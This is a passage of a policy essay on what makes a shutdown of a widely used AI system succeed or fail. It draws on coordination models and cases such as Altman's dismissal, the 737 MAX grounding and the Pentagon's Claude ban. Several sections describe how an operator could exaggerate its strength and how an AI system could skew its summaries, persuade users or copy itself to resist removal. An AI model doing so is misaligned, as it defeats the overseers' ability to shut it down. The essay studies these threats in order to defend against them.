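An AI operator that survives a call for a shutdown might likewise use the following months to strengthen its position. It could sign longer contracts, bring in a politically influential investor or offer its service cheaply to government departments. Regulators who fail once may therefore face a stronger operator and more doubtful institutions the next time.

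### Who would resist an AI shutdown

A hospital that fears being the only one to disconnect needs reassurance that others will too. The same reassurance won't win over a party that would lose from a successful shutdown, and it may make that party resist harder because it learns that the shutdown is likely to succeed. Removal can therefore fail even when everyone can communicate freely and tells the truth.

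Many parties would lose something if the system were shut down, but only some could do much to prevent it. The operator's main investor might replace a chief executive who wanted to comply with a shutdown order. A cloud provider could keep its copies running while its lawyers contested the order. A ministry that uses the system for defence could ask for an exemption, and each exemption gives the operator revenue and a reason to keep its machines on. A small software firm whose only product depends on the system might lose everything, but it could do little beyond complaining to its member of parliament, unless thousands of such firms complained together.

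Institutions that depend on the AI system could support or resist a shutdown. A hospital with a good fallback may want the shutdown to succeed. A hospital that has dismissed its scheduling clerks might prefer the suspected danger of keeping the system to months of cancelled operations. It would then resist for much the same reason a presidential guard resists a coup, which is that it stands to lose from the removal, although it could resist only through delay and publicity.

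Investors can lose money and engineers can lose their jobs, but nobody will imprison them for having supported the operator, as can happen to a ruler's guards after a coup. They should be easier to win over than guards, if someone can make up their losses.

### Compensation and guarantees

Suppose a successful shutdown would cost a cloud provider 50. An attempt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding if the provider keeps hosting the system and a 90 per cent chance if it stops. Stopping therefore adds 25 to the provider's expected loss. The government offers to pay the provider if it stops and the shutdown succeeds. The payment has to be at least about 28, since the provider would receive it 90 per cent of the time. This is well below 50 because the provider might have lost the business even if it had kept hosting the system.

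But if the provider thinks the government is only half likely to keep its word, the payment has to be about 56, which is more than the whole loss. This problem is extreme for plotters, because nobody can hold a new junta to its promises. A government that orders a lawful shutdown will still exist afterwards, and its courts can enforce a contract. It could also put the money in a fund that an independent body controls.

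Guarantees could take several forms besides cash. A government could rent the computing power that the shutdown frees, pay engineers while they look for other work, or reserve another supplier's capacity for hospitals. Investors would be the hardest to satisfy, because they paid for future growth, and the public would probably object to compensating them for a system that regulators consider dangerous.

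Promises to one group can alarm another. According to Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, she found in her work on peace agreements that bringing former rebels into the state can increase the risk of a coup. Existing elites fear losing status, and the rebels gain resources that would help them carry one out. Her examples are Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999. Similarly, if a government reserved all the spare capacity for hospitals, banks might oppose a shutdown they would otherwise have accepted.

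Compensating institutions for a shutdown can also encourage them to depend on the AI system. A bank that expects the state to cover its losses has less reason to pay for a fallback. The government could reduce this problem by paying only institutions that had tested a fallback beforehand, but the least prepared would then have the most reason to resist the shutdown.

### Edmond's model of a regime that exaggerates its strength

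An incumbent can also deter people who want it gone by persuading them that an attempt to remove it will fail. The economist Chris Edmond models this in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013). Edmond starts from a global game and adds a regime that knows its own strength and can spend resources to raise everyone's estimate of it by the same amount. Citizens can't see how much the regime has exaggerated, but they know it may have and allow for that.

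Exaggerating a regime's strength can work even on people who expect it. A very weak regime doesn't exaggerate, because surviving that way would take more effort than survival is worth. A very strong one doesn't need to. The regimes in between do exaggerate, so a citizen who hears that the regime is strong can't tell whether it is. In the simplest version of the model, where each extra bit of exaggeration takes the same effort, all the regimes that exaggerate aim for the same apparent strength and look exactly alike.

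Suppose an AI operator's strength is the share of institutions that must leave before it gives up, which we call its critical mass. Every institution has a belief threshold of one-half and initially considers every critical mass equally likely. The operator's gain from surviving is its critical mass minus the share of institutions that leave. Making the critical mass look 0.1 higher is as bad for the operator as losing 5 per cent of its customers. The next table shows the results for different standard deviations of the error in the institutions' estimates. If the operator didn't exaggerate, the shutdown would succeed in every row when the critical mass was below 0.50.

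| Typical error in institutions' estimates | Shutdown succeeds if critical mass is below |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |

More precise estimates help the operator here. When estimates vary widely, raising them all slightly changes few decisions, and in the top row it isn't worthwhile. When estimates are close together, the same increase moves nearly all of them above the level at which institutions stay. An operator with a critical mass of 0.2 would have to close in the second row, but in the third it survives by making its critical mass look like 0.47.

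Edmond's main result is that a regime can benefit when citizens have more information, provided it can distort that information easily enough. Making information harder to distort hurts the regime. In the third row, making exaggeration twice as hard raises the cutoff from 0.17 to 0.27, and when it is eight times as hard, the operator stops exaggerating and the cutoff returns to 0.50. Edmond argues that radio and mass newspapers helped the totalitarian regimes of the early twentieth century by giving people more information and by making it less reliable. The overall effect of social media is uncertain in this account because it can make information both more plentiful and harder for a regime to control.

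Baker and colleagues adapt Edmond's framework to build an index of how reliable information is in each country. The index averages 0.12 in years without a coup attempt, 0.21 in years with a failed one and 0.27 in years with a successful one. This pattern fits the idea that reliable information helps people coordinate. But the differences are small relative to the variation within each group, and countries with coups also differ from others in wealth and political institutions.

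A later paper, *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), gives the regime's defender more options, including sending different messages to different people. The defender's best strategy is to tell some people the truth and others that the regime is slightly stronger than it is. Nobody can tell which kind of message they have received, and this uncertainty protects the regime better than any public announcement. The defender has to commit to its strategy in advance, which real governments and companies can seldom do.

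### What an operator could do

An operator has ordinary, mostly legal ways to make a shutdown less likely. It can lobby against a law that would allow one. It can sign customers to exclusive contracts, so that they have no second supplier ready and lose more if they leave. It can also publish reassuring reports about the system's safety, its finances or the loyalty of its customers. Many of these reports will be true, and a company that believes its product is safe is entitled to say so.

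Reports about loyalty come closest to Edmond's model. A statement that 95 per cent of customers have renewed their contracts suggests to a hospital that a shutdown would fail, though it gives no information about whether the system is dangerous. Even an accurate statement could mislead if most of those customers renewed before the danger became known. Exaggeration may also be easy, since about four in five of the financial firms in the survey described earlier relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Outside audits and penalties for false statements would make exaggeration riskier. Publishing more of the operator's own figures would not, and in the model it could make matters worse.

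In Edmond's model, the regime faces citizens who decide alone, but large banks employ analysts and can telephone each other. The banks could discover that an operator had told them different things, so an operator could probably mislead them less than the model implies. The model fits small institutions better, because they have nobody to check what suppliers tell them.

### What people learn through the system itself

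An AI system could affect its own shutdown in a way that an ordinary supplier's product could not, because institutions use it to find out what is going on. A hospital manager might ask it to summarise a regulator's notice, search for news about other hospitals' plans and draft a letter to those hospitals. If the summary left out the date on which everyone was to disconnect, even by accident, the manager could miss the signal.

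In Edmond's terms, such mistakes matter most when they are all in the same direction. If the system made random errors, some hospitals would think a shutdown more likely than it was and others less likely. If it consistently described shutdowns as impractical, perhaps because of its training data, it would shift thousands of estimates the same way, as the regime does in the model. Its answers are also private, so a hundred managers could each receive the same accurate summary without knowing that the others had.

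Experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds when someone instructs them to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

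Personal details made more difference in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person. Much more capable models have appeared since both experiments, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

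Neither experiment is evidence that an AI system would use persuasion to avoid being shut down, because the researchers told the models what to argue. The participants had little at stake and no colleagues to consult, and they were changing their opinions about political questions, whereas a hospital that already wants to disconnect is trying to predict what banks and other hospitals will do. A shift of a few points in a manager's opinion might not affect the board's decision. An AI system might also resist a shutdown itself, which would add to the resistance from people.

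Institutions can guard against much of this without knowing whether the system is biased. A regulator could send its notices directly to named people at each hospital and bank, who would read the original instead of a summary and confirm receipt by telephone. It could publish a list of those who had confirmed, so each institution could see that the others had been given the same date.

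## Past attempts to remove something that many relied on

No government has shut down an AI system that hospitals and banks had depended on for years. The closest precedents are attempts to remove a chief executive, an aircraft, a chatbot model and a military supplier. In each case, someone with a claim to authority gave the order, and the result depended largely on how others responded.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

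OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so it did not answer to investors. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board could even have halted the company's efforts to build human-level AI. Its six members were Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders were the majority that dismissed Altman.

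More than 700 employees depended on OpenAI, and many expected Altman to raise the money it needed to keep going. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) recounts that Altman's dismissal seemed to catch Microsoft off guard, even though Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built its technology into its own products.

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever told staff that the dismissal was needed to ensure OpenAI's work benefited everyone, which some took as a reference to safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then wrote to staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. On Sunday evening the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and he also denied that a disagreement over safety was the cause.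 After three days, employees had heard several reasons ruled out and almost nothing in their place, so anyone inclined to defend the board had little to say to a sceptical colleague.

Meanwhile, there were growing signs that the decision might not last. Brockman resigned within hours, and by Saturday he and Altman were pitching a new company to investors. Forbes reported that some of OpenAI's investors wanted Microsoft to join them in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. That night a senior executive told staff that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. On Sunday Altman was back in the building for talks, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him, was among the executives pressing for his reinstatement. OpenAI's board really had changed the chief executive, so it had no need to bluff as plotters "making a fact" do, but its staff had good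 reason to think the change would soon be undone.

Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research division there. Employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. It had roughly 500 signatures when journalists published it on Monday morning, and Platformer reported that more than 95 per cent of employees had signed by mid-afternoon. Sutskever apologised for his part in the dismissal and also signed.

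Microsoft's promise mattered because it made quitting much safer. Suppose an employee would lose 8 by quitting if the others stayed, and 4 by staying if the others quit. By the earlier formula, the employee needs to be at least 67 per cent sure of a mass departure before joining it. If a guaranteed job cuts the loss from quitting alone to 1, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Signing the letter was safer still, because the signers were threatening to quit and had not yet done so.

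Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board. ChatGPT kept running throughout, so its customers never had to take sides.

### Why the staff signed

Loyalty is the simplest explanation, since Altman was popular inside the company and people who admired him had an obvious reason to sign early. But Time magazine later reported that senior managers had complained to the board about him, which led the board to expect more support from them than it got. A manager who complains in private may still be unwilling to back a removal that looks likely to fail.

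Employees also had a financial reason to want the old arrangement back, even if they were indifferent to Altman. Investors valued OpenAI at up to $90 billion, many employees held stakes in its future profits, and some were about to sell part of theirs. Those stakes could have become worthless if the company had fallen apart, although an employee who trusted Microsoft to match the lost stake would have had less at risk.

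Fear of collapse could have moved people who didn't care about Altman or money. A safety researcher who wanted to work on the most advanced models had little reason to stay at a company that everyone else was leaving. Employees added to this fear by reporting in the letter that the board had told executives the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

Employees also faced pressure from colleagues to sign. If 95 per cent of about 770 people had signed, fewer than 40 had not, and anyone with the list could identify them. If Altman returned, they would be working for him. Signing did not commit anyone to quit, so an employee with doubts could sign to avoid this risk while giving up almost nothing.

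To separate these explanations, researchers would need the time of each signature, because loyal employees should have signed first, while pressure would have grown with the number of names. They would also need the size of each person's stake and an anonymous survey of what people wanted. The jump from 500 names to nearly everyone within hours looks like a threshold cascade, in which each person signs once enough others have, but it would also have happened if people in California had woken up and read their messages. Loyalty probably started the letter, Microsoft's offer made it credible, and fear and pressure brought in many of the rest. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees expected Altman to win, but weaker evidence that 95 per cent of them wanted him to.

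Platformer argues that the board could not have won even if it had explained itself well. The reader of the Second Thoughts essay who thought people turned against the board because it gave no reason would presumably disagree. The events fit both views, because the board never gave a full explanation. A regulator planning a shutdown could avoid this uncertainty by publishing its evidence along with the order, before others start guessing at its motives.

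### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Each country's aviation authority could ban the aircraft from its own airspace, but by custom most follow the authority that certified the design, which was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 60 airlines were flying nearly 390 of the aircraft, and their passengers had already booked seats.

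| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia | Grounded their airlines' MAXs | China cited similarities between the crashes, and Indonesia wanted inspections |
| 11 | FAA | Told other authorities that the MAX was airworthy | It had no data linking the crashes |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and others, then the European Union's agency | Suspended MAX flights | Precaution |
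| 12 | FAA | Declined to ground the MAX | Its review had found no systemic performance problem |
| 13 | Canada | Closed its airspace to the MAX | Satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths |
| 13 | United States | Grounded the MAX | The satellite data and evidence from the crash site |

The authorities that acted on 12 March had little technical evidence beyond what they had the day before. Britain's authority said it was acting as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. The recorders reached investigators in France only on 14 March, after the last major authority had acted. This suggests that some authorities were responding to each other. However, many might have acted on the Monday or Tuesday without knowing what the others were doing, because they all knew about the same two crashes and needed time to meet and draft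 an order.

Each ban also gave everyone else more reason to ground the MAX, whatever they thought of the evidence. The aircraft became less useful to its owners with every country it could no longer enter. When Britain closed its airspace to the MAX, two Turkish Airlines flights on their way there had to turn back. An authority that was almost alone in still allowing the aircraft to fly would also have taken most of the blame for a third crash.

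Evidence probably mattered most on Wednesday 13 March. Canada and the United States both cited the satellite data, and the FAA had said publicly that it would act if it received data that justified doing so. But the FAA was nearly isolated by then, and senators and cabin crew unions were demanding a grounding. The grounding therefore involved both imitation and shared evidence, with imitation the more plausible explanation for Tuesday's decisions.

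The grounding spread around the world while the most senior authority, the FAA, was still defending the aircraft. Singh's findings on rank would suggest the reverse order, since coups usually fail when the top of the army opposes them. One reason for the difference is that each country's authority could act without waiting for many others to join it. Any country that banned the MAX immediately protected people in its own airspace, whatever the FAA did. A hospital can likewise act alone to withdraw an AI agent's access to its records, but it would need others to act too if it hoped to stop an AI system everywhere.

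The decision was also easier because airlines had other aircraft. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, had only 34 of them in a fleet of about 750. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service longer, which was expensive but did not stop air travel. If an AI system did most of the scheduling in most hospitals, regulators would have much more to fear from a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary.

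Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days but took far longer to let it fly again. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight control software, and Europe followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Each authority wanted to check the repairs for itself. Institutions that stopped using an AI system on the same day might likewise return to it years apart, even if its operator had fixed the fault.

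### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. The company didn't need anyone's agreement because it ran the service. It apparently expected users to welcome a more capable replacement.

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Lai found that some users had built their work around the model's habits and others valued it as a companion. Lai also concluded that the loss of choice helped to turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are not typical users, so the study explains why the protesters objected but can't show how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

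The day after GPT-5's release, Altman answered questions on Reddit and promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. By 12 August it was back in the model menu for all of them, but users who did not pay had to stay with GPT-5. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

The users who protested the removal of GPT-4o had an easier task than institutions that want to shut a system down. They only had to convince one company that they were numerous or valuable enough to matter, and they could do so without leaving together or bearing a loss. Before the protest, a person who missed GPT-4o could not easily tell whether anyone else did. Public complaints let both users and OpenAI see how many people missed it.

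OpenAI tried again in 2026. On 29 January it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to its decision despite renewed protests. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about the first withdrawal had influenced newer models, which gave users more control over the chatbot's warmth and style.

These two events are the closest here to a controlled comparison, because the same company removed the same model from the same service twice. The second attempt succeeded. It came with 15 days' notice, better substitutes and far fewer active users, but these changes happened together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Use had fallen to 0.1 per cent partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and offered GPT-4o only to subscribers. That share still represents hundreds of thousands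 of people, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

A company could deliberately copy this sequence by first no longer making the old system the default, then waiting until most users had left, and finally switching it off. That would suit an outdated product much better than a dangerous one, because the danger would continue for months. Even in February, OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, so under the definition used here, the model had not been fully shut down, although it had lost its main audience.

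### The US government's order to stop using Claude

OpenAI chose when to withdraw its own model, but in February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted them available for every lawful purpose.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for the company to give way, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Shortly after the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. CBS News reports that civilian agencies had to stop immediately, while the Defense Department had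 up to six months.

The longer deadline reflected how much the military relied on Claude, which was part of the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Capital Brief says the system was helping to select and rank targets in the American campaign in Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks with Anthropic, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

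Organizations with less to lose by dropping Claude moved faster. FedScoop reported in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) that agencies across the government soon began halting their use of Claude, though some took no action or only temporary steps. Defence technology companies also dropped it, even though Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no power to stop them from buying its products for other work. A contractor that kept Claude risked its Pentagon business whatever other contractors did. In the model, this risk is a fine large enough to reduce the belief threshold to zero, so the contractors had no need to coordinate. They also acted before any court had ruled on the ban's legality, which suggests that they feared the Pentagon's reaction more than they trusted Anthropic's legal argument.

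The military itself took months to replace Claude. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but the deal did not put its models into working systems. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

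On 10 September, 195 days after the order and two weeks after the six-month limit, Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers. The Palantir work had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even a single, hierarchical organisation with a deadline, other suppliers and a large budget could not finish the move in six months.

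Michael said that military users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was an official who had pushed for the change, so he had an incentive to describe it as a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That difference doesn't show that the replacements were worse, because it came partly from restrictions on the government's AI platform, which did not let this official build agents or connect the models to an inbox.

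On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. She ruled against the broader measures partly because the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work at the same time, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. But four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

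The judges in the Washington majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that heavily restricted models might shut down "unexpectedly" and cause military operations to fail, even though Anthropic had denied having a kill switch for the deployed copies. While worry about dependence is usually a reason for the hospital to keep its supplier, it became a reason for the Pentagon to remove its own, because the Pentagon preferred a planned replacement to a possible unplanned stop.

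The order was also much narrower than a shutdown. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept serving its other customers, and Claude kept running. In June, Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the company had released those models only days before, so few customers can have come to depend on them. Any that did would still have had to rebuild their own systems around other models, as the Pentagon had to, however quickly Anthropic cut off access.

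### Comparing the cases

| Removal | Who gave the order | Who depended on the incumbent | What shifted expectations | How long it took | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Staff, investors and Microsoft | A thin explanation, a job offer and a public letter | Reversed in under five days | Altman, with a mostly new board |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | National authorities, each for its own airspace | Airlines and passengers | A second crash, other countries' bans and satellite data | Three days | Older aircraft, then a repaired MAX |
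| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Individual users | Public complaints | Return promised in a day | GPT-4o again, for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | A small share of users | Advance notice and falling use | 15 days from the announcement | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and defence secretary | Military units and contractors | A formal order and the threat to contractors | About 90 per cent of classified work in 195 days | OpenAI's models, Grok and others |

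The times in the table measure different things. Authorities took three days to agree that the MAX should stop flying, while the 195 days included most of the work of replacing Claude. Institutions could likewise stop using an AI system soon after a decision to shut it down but take much longer to replace it. Hospitals, for example, might all disconnect on the agreed morning and still need half a year to get their work back to normal.

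Substitutes helped whichever side could offer them. Spare aircraft made it easier to ground the MAX, and rival models made it possible to replace Claude. At OpenAI, however, the offer of jobs at Microsoft gave the staff somewhere else to go, which helped defeat the removal of Sam Altman. A regulator therefore has to consider the alternatives available to both the operator's customers and its supporters. An operator's engineers might help a shutdown if another company would hire them, or they might take the same system to that company and start again.

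Authority was enough to remove something when the person giving the order also controlled it, but even then the removal could be reversed. OpenAI switched GPT-4o off without asking anyone, then switched it back on because customers objected. OpenAI's board had clear legal power over the chief executive but no comparable power over the company's employees. The FAA had more influence than any other aviation authority but could not make other countries keep their airspace open.

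These cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't show how often removals succeed. They stand out because they were sudden, public and well documented, and a different selection might have led to different conclusions. Companies routinely retire old software with little protest, and boards regularly replace chief executives who then leave quietly. The selection also omits removals that were proposed but never ordered, just as lists of coups omit abandoned plots.

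There is also no sign that an AI system opposed its own removal in these cases. People defended GPT-4o, and Anthropic's lawyers opposed Claude's removal from government. Shutting down a system that could mislead its users about what others were planning, or copy itself elsewhere, would raise problems that grounding an aircraft does not.

Most of the dependent parties also had alternatives. Airlines had older aircraft, ChatGPT users had GPT-5, and the Pentagon had several companies competing for its business. It would be harder to shut down a system whose users had dismissed the staff who once did the work and whose rivals had the same fault. The best evidence would come from places where a service that many institutions shared stopped for months and nobody could replace it.
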